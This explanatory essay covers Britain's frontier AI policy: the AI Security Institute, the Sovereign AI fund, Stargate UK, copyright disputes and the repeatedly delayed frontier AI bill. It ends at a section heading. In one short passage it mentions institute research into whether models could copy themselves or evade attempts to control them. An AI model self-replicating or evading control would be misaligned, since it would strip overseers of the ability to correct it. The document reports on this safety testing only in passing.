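# Britain's ambition to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker" and its missing frontier AI rules

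## What did Britain promise on frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Since 2024 British ministers have promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. They have also promised to make Britain an "AI maker, not an AI taker", which meant backing British companies at the frontier and giving existing frontier developers good reasons to work with the British state. That ambition became official policy on 13 January 2025. By December 2026 the government had still not introduced a bill containing the binding rules in Parliament.

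### Frontier models and the institute that tests them

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contrasts frontier AI with conventional tools, which do one specific job. A frontier model can draft a contract or debug a program, and a model that can find a security flaw for an engineer to fix can find the same flaw for a thief. Because these models are general-purpose, much of the risk exists before anyone decides what to use them for. The committee also noted that most of the companies building the best models have their headquarters in the United States or China. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, with a London headquarters and an American owner.

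The British government deals with these companies largely through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched in 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park. By its own account, the institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce and was then called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In July 2026 the prime minister moved it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

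The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation that reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. They study questions such as how much a model helps with a cyberattack, and whether it could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. AISI's best-known work depends on pre-release access, meaning a developer's permission for a government body to test a model before the public can use it. The testers look for weaknesses that the developer can fix before release, and they tell ministers what the newest models can do.

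AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). That goodwill might not be enough. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

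AISI also cannot stop a release. It can only tell people about a worrying finding. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI warned at the end of November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister earlier that year, could quote the warning and call for international action, but no British statute let AISI act on it.

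### The promise of binding rules

The Conservatives had relied on existing regulators to apply broad principles, and on what they called "voluntary measures on developers", as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their testing data, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* by the law firm Bird & Bird. Kyle also said that Labour would put AISI on a statutory footing. Transformer, a publication that follows AI policy, expected the resulting law to resemble a formal version of companies' existing voluntary commitments.

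Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election turned this into one clause. In the growth chapter, *Kickstart economic growth*, the party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The clause comes at the end of a paragraph about a new Regulatory Innovation Office, which was to help regulators speed up approvals. Earlier in the chapter, Labour promised to support the AI sector and remove planning barriers to data centres. The chapter does not mention any conflict between attracting the industry and binding its largest companies.

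Two weeks after the election, the wording had softened. The King's Speech is the address in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws. In the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), ministers undertook to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" that would "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". When a plan already had a bill, the published text usually names it in square brackets, as it does for the Employment Rights Bill in the sentence before the one on AI. The AI sentence names no bill. This surprised people because an AI bill had been widely predicted before the speech, Euronews (2024) reported. The government announced more than 35 other bills that day, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024).

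How much would "binding" have changed? Suppose that a developer trains a model with an unusual talent for breaking into banking software.

Under a voluntary commitment, a developer says it will let AISI test a model before release. If it changes its mind, it may lose some goodwill but faces no penalty. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that a company cooperating on these terms can still launch a model that officials have not seen or keep quiet about an incident. It also need not do anything if officials think a model is unsafe and it disagrees.

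A sector regulator's rules are binding, but only within its field. Financial regulators can hold a bank responsible for how it uses an AI model. They have much less power over a criminal who uses the same model, and they do not decide whether the developer should have released it. Ministers have relied on rules of this kind. In a May 2026 exchange published by Westminster Brief, an MP complained that voluntary commitments through AISI were insufficient, and the minister replied that a series of regulations already applied to AI "at the point of use".

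A frontier obligation is a duty that a statute places on an AI developer because of what its models can do. It might require the developer to test a model for those capabilities, report an incident or give officials access, and it would apply regardless of who the customers are. Labour's manifesto clause points to this kind of duty, but Britain still has none.

Lawmakers also have to choose what triggers a frontier obligation. A market rule applies to any model sold or used in a country, wherever it was built. A location rule applies to developing or training models inside the country, so a company can escape it by doing that work elsewhere. The choice matters a lot for Britain because most of the companies in question train their models abroad. Labour's phrases about companies "developing" powerful models would fit either kind of rule, and Bird & Bird found nothing in the speech or its background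 notes about what the requirements would contain.

### The plan to become a maker

Within days of taking office, Starmer's government also commissioned a plan for the AI economy from Matt Clifford, a technology investor. The government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025, and Starmer endorsed it the same day.

Most of Clifford's fifty recommendations cover things that many governments want: more computing power, better public data, more trained people, and wider use of AI in hospitals, schools and firms. Clifford expected most advanced economies to do much of this soon. To be among the biggest winners, Britain would have to go further. The last part of the Action Plan says the country should be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI" and should have national champions, which are domestic companies that the state backs to give the country a strong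 position in an industry. Clifford wanted them at the critical layers of the "AI stack", which runs from chips and data centres to finished applications, and above all at the frontier.

Clifford did not expect the market to deliver this. Frontier models in 2024 took 10,000 times as much computing power to train as those of 2019, and he thought the leading firms were so far ahead that private investors alone would not fund a new challenger in the next two or three years. He believed the state would have to be more active, and he looked to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s as examples.

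These agencies are an odd pair because they worked so differently. MITI steered credit, licences and import protection towards Japanese manufacturers it wanted to grow. The Economic Development Board courted foreign multinationals and helped them with land, workers and tax relief. Clifford's plan allows for both methods. Recommendation 50 is for a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, which might help founders start companies, back young firms as they grow, or form partnerships with companies "already at the frontier". Clifford counted DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners", though Google had owned it since 2014. The difference matters a good deal for regulation, because a government has some influence over a domestic company it helped to build, but has to keep a foreign company happy if it wants to attract it.

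Being an AI maker would bring Britain a share of the profits, jobs and tax from what might be the most important technology of the age. Starmer made much the same point in the foreword to the official response, dividing the world into countries that would export AI breakthroughs and countries that would have to import them. Being a maker would also bring influence. Clifford argued that the people and countries who decide how AI systems operate and what values they reflect, "including their approach to safety", will have great power over everyone else's lives. National champions would give Britain a say in those decisions. Safety is therefore one of Clifford's reasons for wanting Britain to be a maker, and the slogan is not purely commercial.

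UK Sovereign AI would offer companies investment, sites for data centres, access to valuable public data, help with recruiting from abroad and closer work with the security services. In exchange, it should secure economic gain for Britain and influence over how frontier AI is governed. Clifford did not explain how supplying a site and some data would give the government a say in how a company tests its models. The government could perhaps write conditions into the contract, but a large developer with several countries bidding for its next data centre could presumably refuse them.

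Clifford defended the whole programme as an "asymmetric bet", in which the potential gains far exceed the potential losses. He argued that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in a decade, though experts on balance expect fast progress to continue. If progress slows, Britain still benefits from using today's models and from the infrastructure and skilled people it has paid for. If fast progress continues, Britain needs a stake in advanced AI to help shape science, technology and work, because otherwise those decisions will be made entirely abroad. He therefore considered investing too little the greater risk.

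This is a better argument for data centres and training than for national champions. In the slow case, the gains Clifford counted on come from infrastructure, talent and the wide use of AI. A state-backed frontier company would be expensive to own in that case, and Clifford conceded that Britain is a medium-sized country with a tight budget. The bet on champions is worthwhile mainly if capabilities keep rising, as they have. But rising capabilities also increase the danger from the models themselves. The bet covers only the trade-off between investing and preparing too little and doing too much, and Clifford dealt with the danger from models separately, under regulation.

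### Recommendation 23

There Clifford began by calling Britain's "pro-innovation" approach "a source of strength relative to other more regulated jurisdictions", and said the government should be careful to preserve it. A few paragraphs later, in the headline of recommendation 23, he asked the government to keep supporting AISI and help it grow. In the text beneath, he added that it was "essential to act quickly to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated".

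The two passages can be reconciled, since a government could leave nearly all of the AI economy to existing regulators and still place duties on half a dozen companies. Clifford also argued in the same section that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest. It is less clear that he was asking for the binding rules Labour had promised, because a minister could also have given businesses clarity by announcing that Britain would never regulate frontier models.

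Clifford also attached the condition that the government should take great care, when writing any rules for frontier models, not to damage AISI's expertise or the "trust and collaboration" it had established with developers. Developers collaborate voluntarily, so this condition counts against rules that would make them less willing to cooperate. One could argue, however, that a legal right to test models would free AISI from needing their consent. Clifford did not say which consideration should take priority.

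The UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) came out the same day. Its short "Regulation" section says only that ministers will set out their approach to AI regulation and ensure that copyright law is competitive. The commitment on frontier AI is further down, in a table of responses to the fifty recommendations. Ministers agreed with recommendation 23 and went further than Clifford had. They would consult on proposed legislation to protect citizens from the critical risks of "the next generation of the most powerful AI models", and they intended to make AISI a statutory body.

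This is similar to the manifesto promise, with some changes. Labour had promised to introduce binding regulation, and ministers now promised to consult on a proposal for it. They also gave a new reason for the law, that it would provide "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth", and listed it before protecting people. The delivery date was given as spring 2025.

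## How has Britain tried to become a maker of frontier AI?

Being a "maker" could mean three things. British owners could control a company that trains frontier models. Foreign-owned companies could do frontier research in Britain, as Google DeepMind does in London. Or British companies could sell frontier developers something they need, such as chips or data centres. In his plan, Clifford asks for all three, but regulation would affect them differently. Frontier obligations would apply to Google DeepMind and to a British equivalent of OpenAI, but would probably not affect a chip designer in Bristol.

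By late 2026 no British-owned company had a model that competed with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Britain hosted a lot of foreign-owned frontier research, but the main companies had arrived before the policy began. The government's money has gone mostly to suppliers and to companies that apply AI to a particular problem, such as designing drugs.

### The Sovereign AI Unit

On the day the Action Plan came out, ministers promised a team to support "our national champions at the frontier of AI". They said it would be as agile as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines (UK Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, 2025).

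The team became the Sovereign AI Unit, which started small. In its first year, it gave researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers, put £8 million into a drug discovery dataset and helped expand a fellowship scheme, according to the UK government's January 2026 progress update. Its venture fund, worth up to £500 million, opened in April 2026, fifteen months after the promise.

The fund offers a start-up between £1 million and £10 million on market terms, fast-track visas, and up to a million hours of processor (GPU) time on public supercomputers, according to Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*. It also began with a round of grants of roughly $1 million to $12 million each for datasets and automated laboratories, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*.

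Jenkins-Smalley's *Britain bets £500M on its own AI future* reported that the fund made its first direct investment in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, while six other companies received supercomputer time. By May 2026 the fund was also backing Ineffable Intelligence and Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). Isomorphic is an odd choice for a sovereign fund because Google's parent company created it out of DeepMind.

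Ineffable is the closest thing in the portfolio to a British frontier developer. Its head, David Silver, used to run Google DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Sovereign AI (2026) describes the company's aim as building agents that discover knowledge for themselves and so get past the limits of human-generated data. This is still a research idea, but if it works, Britain could have a frontier developer without first matching the American companies at what they already do.

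Cosine, one of the six companies with supercomputer time, has a more conventional plan. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the company signed up BT, HSBC, the defence company BAE and others to build Lumen Sovereign, a British frontier model that it would train on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. The fund's standard offer of at most one million GPU-hours could be plenty for a specialised model or for testing a new method, but it seems far too little for a frontier model. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024.

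The gap in money is even larger. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round, roughly sixty times the size of the Sovereign AI fund, which is worth about $675 million. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, used his October 2026 Budget to announce more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies. If that whole package had gone into the fund, the total would still have been about 4% of OpenAI's round.

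Very little of it did. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an extra £60 million for the fund. AISI got twice as much, and another £295 million went to biosecurity and cyber defence. That other spending may well be worthwhile, but it mainly protects Britain from what others make.

Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) says the fund will concentrate resources where Britain has a chance of winning and will not try to outspend larger economies. On its website, the fund adds that Britain "does not need to build every model" and can instead set the conditions under which people trust them. This is a sensible aim for a £500 million fund, but it is more modest than the national champions at the frontier that ministers had promised.

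### British companies elsewhere in the supply chain

The fund looks better suited to the rest of the AI stack, where a smaller company can matter. In November 2026 it joined a funding round for Fractile, which designs AI chips in London and Bristol. The round raised more than £500 million and valued Fractile at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). A British company with a faster or cheaper chip could sell to frontier developers worldwide.

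But the state's part in such deals can be small. If the fund kept to its advertised limit of £10 million, it supplied at most 2% of Fractile's round. Later that month it backed Agon, a defence AI company, in a $70 million round that valued it at $450 million. Wraight (2026) reported in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* that the government did not disclose how much it contributed.

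A small stake in a chip or drug-design company seems unlikely to give the government the influence over frontier AI that Clifford wanted in return for state help. Even a larger stake would give ministers no say over how OpenAI tests a model.

These companies may not stay British. The fund's managers name DeepMind and the chip designer Arm as Britain's standout successes, but Google owns DeepMind, and the Japanese company SoftBank owns most of Arm. The managers say that British companies have too often had to raise capital abroad, and hope to fix this. However, an investor with a few per cent of the shares cannot usually stop a sale.

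### Public computers and growth zones

Ministers have committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Isambard-AI opened in July 2025, and in the January 2026 update the government promised a sixfold expansion at Cambridge by spring 2026. It has also set aside up to £250 million for cloud computing and £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

The UK government's Action Plan assumes in a footnote that the computing power AI requires will grow fourfold every year, or about a thousandfold over five years. On Clifford's own assumption, even twentyfold growth would leave the public machines about fifty times smaller relative to those needs in 2030 than they were in 2025. Clifford wrote that Britain had to "run to stand still", but growth at this rate would leave its public computing further behind.

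He designed the programme for research, start-ups and emergencies, not to train a rival to GPT or Gemini. He expected public machines to be the smallest part of Britain's computing supply. Private companies would build most of the rest, with help from AI Growth Zones, where the government speeds up planning approval and access to electricity.

By January 2026 ministers had designated five zones, which they credited with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. The investment figure presumably includes a lot of money not yet spent, because the update that gives it also lists taking the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do. The government wants 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, but an analysis cited in Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* found this out of reach unless operators speed up.

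### Google DeepMind and the American developers

Britain's best claim to be an AI maker is Google DeepMind. Its work in London brings Britain skilled jobs, tax revenue and experienced people such as Silver who leave to start new companies. But its American owner ultimately decides how much it spends, where it trains its models and when it releases them.

This arrangement complicates the choice between a market rule and a location rule. Researchers in London can design a model and train it on Google's computers abroad. A location rule on research would cover their work, but one on training runs could miss it. A market rule would avoid this problem.

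The policy deserves little credit for DeepMind, which was founded in London in 2010, and it did not bring the other big American companies to the city. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta already had what Clifford called significant offices there when he published his plan. OpenAI had about 100 staff in Britain in July 2025, according to Computer Weekly, and said it would add more.

The government signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the main frontier developers in 2025. Anthropic's, signed in February, was largely about using its Claude models in public services. OpenAI signed in July and agreed to explore uses of AI in the public sector, help develop sovereign AI capability and work on security research. Google DeepMind signed in December and said it would open an automated laboratory for materials research in Britain. In return, the companies got a closer relationship with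 the government, a very large potential customer.

Neither side can enforce a memorandum of this kind, and OpenAI called its commitments "non-binding". If ministers wanted safety conditions in exchange for access to the British state, these agreements did not give them any they could enforce.

The relationships were still active in late 2026. In October, HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had offered credits worth up to £200 million for the use of their models in a new government laboratory on biological threats, and that Google DeepMind had agreed to a partnership for the laboratory. The credits are worth more than three times what the same package added to the fund for British companies. They presumably cost the developers less than their face value, and leave an important part of British biosecurity dependent on American models. In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka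 Narayan, said that Britain could not rely entirely on technology built overseas.

Britain also signed the Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. The deal covered cooperation on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and it was not legally binding either. American companies announced plans to invest billions of pounds in British infrastructure at about the same time. In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal in a dispute over wider trade terms.

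### Stargate UK

The best-known of those investment plans was Stargate UK, a data-centre project involving OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale. Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* describes it as part of the wider transatlantic agreement. One of the project's aims was "sovereign compute", which lets an organisation process sensitive data without sending it abroad.

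The partners described Stargate UK as a platform for deploying OpenAI's technology in Britain, which suggests it would mostly have run models OpenAI had trained elsewhere. If so, the project would have better equipped Britain to use frontier AI, with some construction work and local control over data, but would have done little to help it make its own.

The announcement was cautiously worded. OpenAI would "explore" taking up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, and the number might later grow to 31,000. Nscale said there would be several sites but named only Cobalt Park in north-east England, which already had about 35 megawatts of data-centre capacity.

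OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. Computer Weekly found no construction or planning applications for new data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). An earlier investigation had found that the site intended for a supercomputer was a scaffolding yard.

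OpenAI said it would go ahead under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy", quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI gave no date. Other people soon offered their own explanations, some of which fit the facts much better than others.

Energy is the most straightforward of the reasons OpenAI gave. Industrial electricity in Britain is expensive, and data centres use a great deal of it. Even critics of the company's other reasons accepted that energy costs mattered. The government had already promised energy discounts for growth zones in north-east England, where Stargate UK was to be built, so either the discount was too small or electricity was not the whole problem.

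**Planning** is an unlikely culprit. With no application at Cobalt Park, no council had the chance to refuse or delay one.

Most reports, including The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026), took OpenAI to mean **copyright** by "regulation". The timing fits, since ministers had put aside their original plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission in late March, about two weeks before the pause, after protests led by musicians such as Elton John and Dua Lipa. But copyright in training data should matter little to a data centre that runs finished models. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called the regulatory explanation "laughable", since developers face similar copyright issues and more regulation in the rest of Europe.

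Capital probably mattered more than OpenAI suggested in its statement. Bloomberg reported that the company was cutting back ambitious spending plans before an expected stock-market listing. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of IT for the British government, thought energy and copyright were real concerns but unlikely to be the only ones. He pointed to the listing, the rising cost of infrastructure, fragile chip supplies and doubts about how soon AI would become profitable. He also noted reports of delays to similar projects in the United States, which British policy cannot explain.

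AI regulation is the least supported explanation for OpenAI's decision to pause Stargate UK. Quinn's *OpenAI Pauses Plans for Stargate UK* links the pause to uncertainty about Britain's unfinished AI rules. Britain had no frontier AI law for OpenAI to object to, though the company may have feared a future one. If so, passing a clear, modest law might have reassured it as much as dropping the idea. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, drew that conclusion and called for an AI bill to give data-centre builders and start-ups some clarity.

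McCluggage also suggested that the pause might be a way to press ministers for clearer support, which is a good reason to treat OpenAI's explanation with caution. A company that wants cheaper electricity and friendlier rules has an obvious interest in saying that their absence is driving it away. Pausing a project also costs very little when nobody has applied for planning permission. Stargate UK therefore shows that ministers can lose a headline investment without regulating frontier AI, but it is little help in estimating how much investment a frontier law would drive away.

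### What limits frontier training in Britain?

A company that wanted to train a frontier model in Britain would need a data centre with enough electricity. In 2025 Microsoft agreed to lease computing capacity at a data centre that Nscale planned to build in Loughton, north-east of London. It pulled out in October 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions*, 2026). The date for connecting the £2 billion site to grid power had slipped to the 2030s, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026). A frontier developer that has to wait four years or more for electricity will train its next several models elsewhere. Nscale said it remained committed to the project.

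It would also need the legal right to use its training data. Training involves copying huge quantities of text and images, and British law generally requires the copyright owner's permission to copy a protected work. An exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, covers only non-commercial research. The European Union also allows commercial mining, unless the owner opts out. Clifford wanted British rules to be at least as competitive as the EU's.

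*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, on the present rules. A developer can lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Buyers therefore thought that Narayan overstated the law by calling frontier training in Britain illegal. The real obstacle is the cost and difficulty of licensing enough material, and the risk of being sued by any owner the developer missed.

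Ministers gave way to the creative industries on their copyright plan, even though AI companies wanted the change and Clifford had asked for reform. This suggests that ministers do not always put attracting AI developers ahead of protecting a domestic industry, at least when that industry has famous members and something obvious to lose.

Getty Images v Stability AI has come closest to testing these rules in court. Getty, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of copying its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability is based in London, but by the time of the trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training in Britain and dropped that part of its claim. The High Court therefore never decided whether training a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed pictures breaks copyright law.

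In November 2025 the court rejected Getty's narrower argument that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy", because the model does not store Getty's pictures. If the court had agreed with Getty, bringing the model into Britain would have been unlawful even if Stability had trained it abroad. This was a first-instance ruling, so it does not bind higher courts.

On that reading, a developer's liability under British copyright law depends on where it trains its model. A developer that trains on unlicensed work in Bristol risks a lawsuit over the copying, but one that does so in Virginia can sell the finished model in Britain without facing that claim. It may still be sued in the United States.

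## What happened to the promised frontier AI law, and why?

Ministers later cited the copyright dispute as a reason for not having an AI bill. But they had already delayed the bill once by the time they linked it to copyright, and it did not reappear after they dropped their copyright plan.

### The short bill

Labour's first plan was modest. According to The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025), ministers intended to introduce a short bill on large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, within months of taking office. It would have required developers to give AISI their models for testing. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had already agreed in November 2023 to let governments test their frontier models before deployment, according to Jackson's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety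 Bill* (2025). For them, the bill would mainly have made a voluntary commitment binding.

On 26 July 2024 Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, promised to "shortly launch a consultation" on the proposals. In November, the month Donald Trump won the American presidential election, Kyle said he would legislate within the next year. Many people expected the bill before Christmas.

The promised law did not come. In January 2025 ministers still promised to consult by the spring, but by late February they had delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest, according to three Labour sources cited in City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. The sources disagreed about the reason. In Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, one says that ministers still had "no hard proposals" for the law. Another says that a bill was ready before Christmas, but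 ministers held it back because it could make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

If the first source was right, there was little to postpone, and ministers may not have decided what they wanted. If the second was right, they knew what they wanted but lost their nerve. Both could be partly right if officials had a draft that ministers had never agreed to.

In public, the science department said only that it was refining its proposals, which would "incentivise innovation and investment", and that it would consult "in due course".

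### The comprehensive bill

In June 2025 The Guardian reported a longer delay. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that covered copyright as well as safety, and it would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which several sources expected in May 2026.

At the time, the government was deadlocked with the House of Lords over a separate data bill. Peers wanted AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had trained on. Ministers refused, and offered the future AI bill as a better place to settle the matter. This may have helped the data bill pass, but it tied the AI bill, a narrow safety measure whose main provision several developers had already accepted voluntarily, to one of the most bitter disputes in British technology policy.

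That summer Patrick Vallance, then science minister, told Parliament that the government remained committed to AI legislation, repeating a sentence Kyle had used a year earlier. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, quoted both in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), written in September just after Liz Kendall replaced Kyle. The consultation had still not opened. Olney had asked for a date in a written question, and the department had answered with general remarks about supporting regulators.

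By November 2025 ministers would not commit to a bill. A minister told peers that the government could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill", according to Hansard, Parliament's official record (*Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). In December Kendall said that Britain might need new legislation on AI chatbots because the Online Safety Act might not cover all of them, as Hersey reported in *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers* (2025). That is a different problem from the one in the manifesto, because a chatbot can harm a teenager even if it is far less capable than frontier models.

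In February 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes wrote in his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) that the government had still not produced draft legislation or a consultation document. He had been promoting his own AI bill since 2023.

### The King's Speech of May 2026

The next King's Speech came on 13 May 2026, as predicted, but did not include the bill. The official notes, *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), cover 37 bills, three of them in draft, and none places duties on frontier developers. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) described AI legislation as "conspicuously absent".

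AI does appear in the notes on the Regulating for Growth Bill. The bill would strengthen the "growth duty", which requires regulators such as the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive to consider economic growth in their decisions. Ministers could issue "strategic steers" to tell each regulator what growth means in its field. The bill would also create "sandbox powers" for the government to relax existing rules temporarily so that a company can test a product in real conditions.

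Shipping is one of the examples in the notes. British law requires a ship to have a master and crew on board, which is a problem for companies that want to run ships without them. The bill would let the government suspend that requirement for a supervised trial and, if the trial succeeded, quickly make the change permanent. The notes also propose AI sandboxes across several sectors.

Officials insisted that the bill was "not about deregulation" and that safeguards would protect consumers and workers. But the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones warned that ministers might gain the power to set aside acts of Parliament permanently on the basis of a pilot. The bill would make it easier to try out AI products that old rules obstruct. It is no substitute for the frontier AI bill Labour had promised, because it would not require anyone to test a frontier model or report an incident.

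### A new prime minister

Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. On 16 July, around the time of the change, a peer asked whether the new prime minister supported the policy of leaving AI to existing regulators. The minister's reply, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did not address Burnham's views. Earlier in the session, she had told the House that the government would "legislate where we need to".

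Eight days later the government launched an AI Taskforce reporting to the prime minister, with Vallance as its chair. He had stepped down as science minister, and the taskforce drew on the one Britain had used during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Saran's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (2026). Its purpose was to get more out of AI, and the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) presents it as a way to put the technology at the centre of government. Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (2026) quotes Vallance calling it a "clear signal" of commitment to the opportunities of AI, science and technology.

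Burnham also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table, but this did not bring a bill any closer. At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese reported. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because it lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and copyright law stood in the way. This is a strange defence, because his government was trying to supply the electricity and data centres and had tried to change the copyright law. It is also irrelevant to models trained elsewhere, which are the ones Britain mostly uses.

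On 12 October Narayan gave a more careful account in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said that no single country could deal with these challenges alone. He also argued that expert institutions matter as much as laws, noting that Parliament's early laws to protect child factory workers had achieved little until Britain appointed inspectors in 1833 to enforce them. But unlike those inspectors, AISI has no laws to enforce.

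Pressure to legislate grew during the autumn. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. In October ministers added a clause on AI agents to the Cyber Bill. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The government's reply to the Joint Committee, two days later, still stressed the role of existing regulators.

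Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that humans must stay in control of AI. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the summit he would host in November 2027, but there was no timetable for a British law.

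### The official explanation

On 4 June 2026, three weeks after the King's Speech, peers debated whether Britain needed an AI bill. A Labour peer asked why ministers had dropped their promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI developers. Lord Clement-Jones called the promise "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Near the end of the debate, a Conservative again asked the minister why the government had changed its approach.

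She answered that the government preferred to regulate AI at the "point of use" because AI is a general-purpose technology and regulators understand their own sectors (Hansard). Another Labour peer had asked about the consultation, but she gave no date for it.

Regulating AI at the point of use is sensible for software that reads hospital scans. But it does not explain why ministers changed course, because their policy left room for a frontier law. A written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page refers to regulating the "vast majority" of AI systems this way, and the promised law was meant only for the few at the frontier.

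### Parliamentary time, uncertainty and AISI's relationships

A shortage of parliamentary time, the usual excuse for a missing bill, is a weak one here. The government found room in its 2026 programme for bills on ticket touts, hotel taxes and removing peerages. Ministers could also have opened a consultation, which needs no parliamentary time, in any month after July 2024.

Changes of minister do not explain much either. Kyle was in charge from the election until September 2025, through the missed Christmas date, the February postponement and the switch to a comprehensive bill. Starmer was still prime minister when the King's Speech left the bill out. A new team may have slowed things down later, but very little was happening by then.

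Ministers may also have been unsure what to put in a law. The source who said there were "no hard proposals" supports this, and it could explain the first missed deadline. The technology was changing fast. In June 2026 peers were discussing Claude Mythos, a model that did not exist when Labour wrote its manifesto and that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. But governments normally consult to find out what a law should contain. The short bill would also have reduced the uncertainty, since it would mainly have let AISI examine new models.

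A fourth possibility is that ministers wanted to protect AISI's voluntary relationships with developers. Clifford had warned against damaging them, and they were clearly useful. The minister told peers in June that AISI had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result. Another peer said AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wanted to protect voluntary cooperation, but did not think this was a reason to leave AISI without powers.

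The timing also counts against this explanation. AISI already had these relationships when Labour promised to legislate, and Kyle planned to make the testing compulsory anyway. In the debates of November 2025 and June and July 2026, ministers praised AISI's access to models but didn't offer it as a reason for having no law. The business secretary made an argument about access in December 2026, but by then the bill had been missing for two years.

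### Copyright

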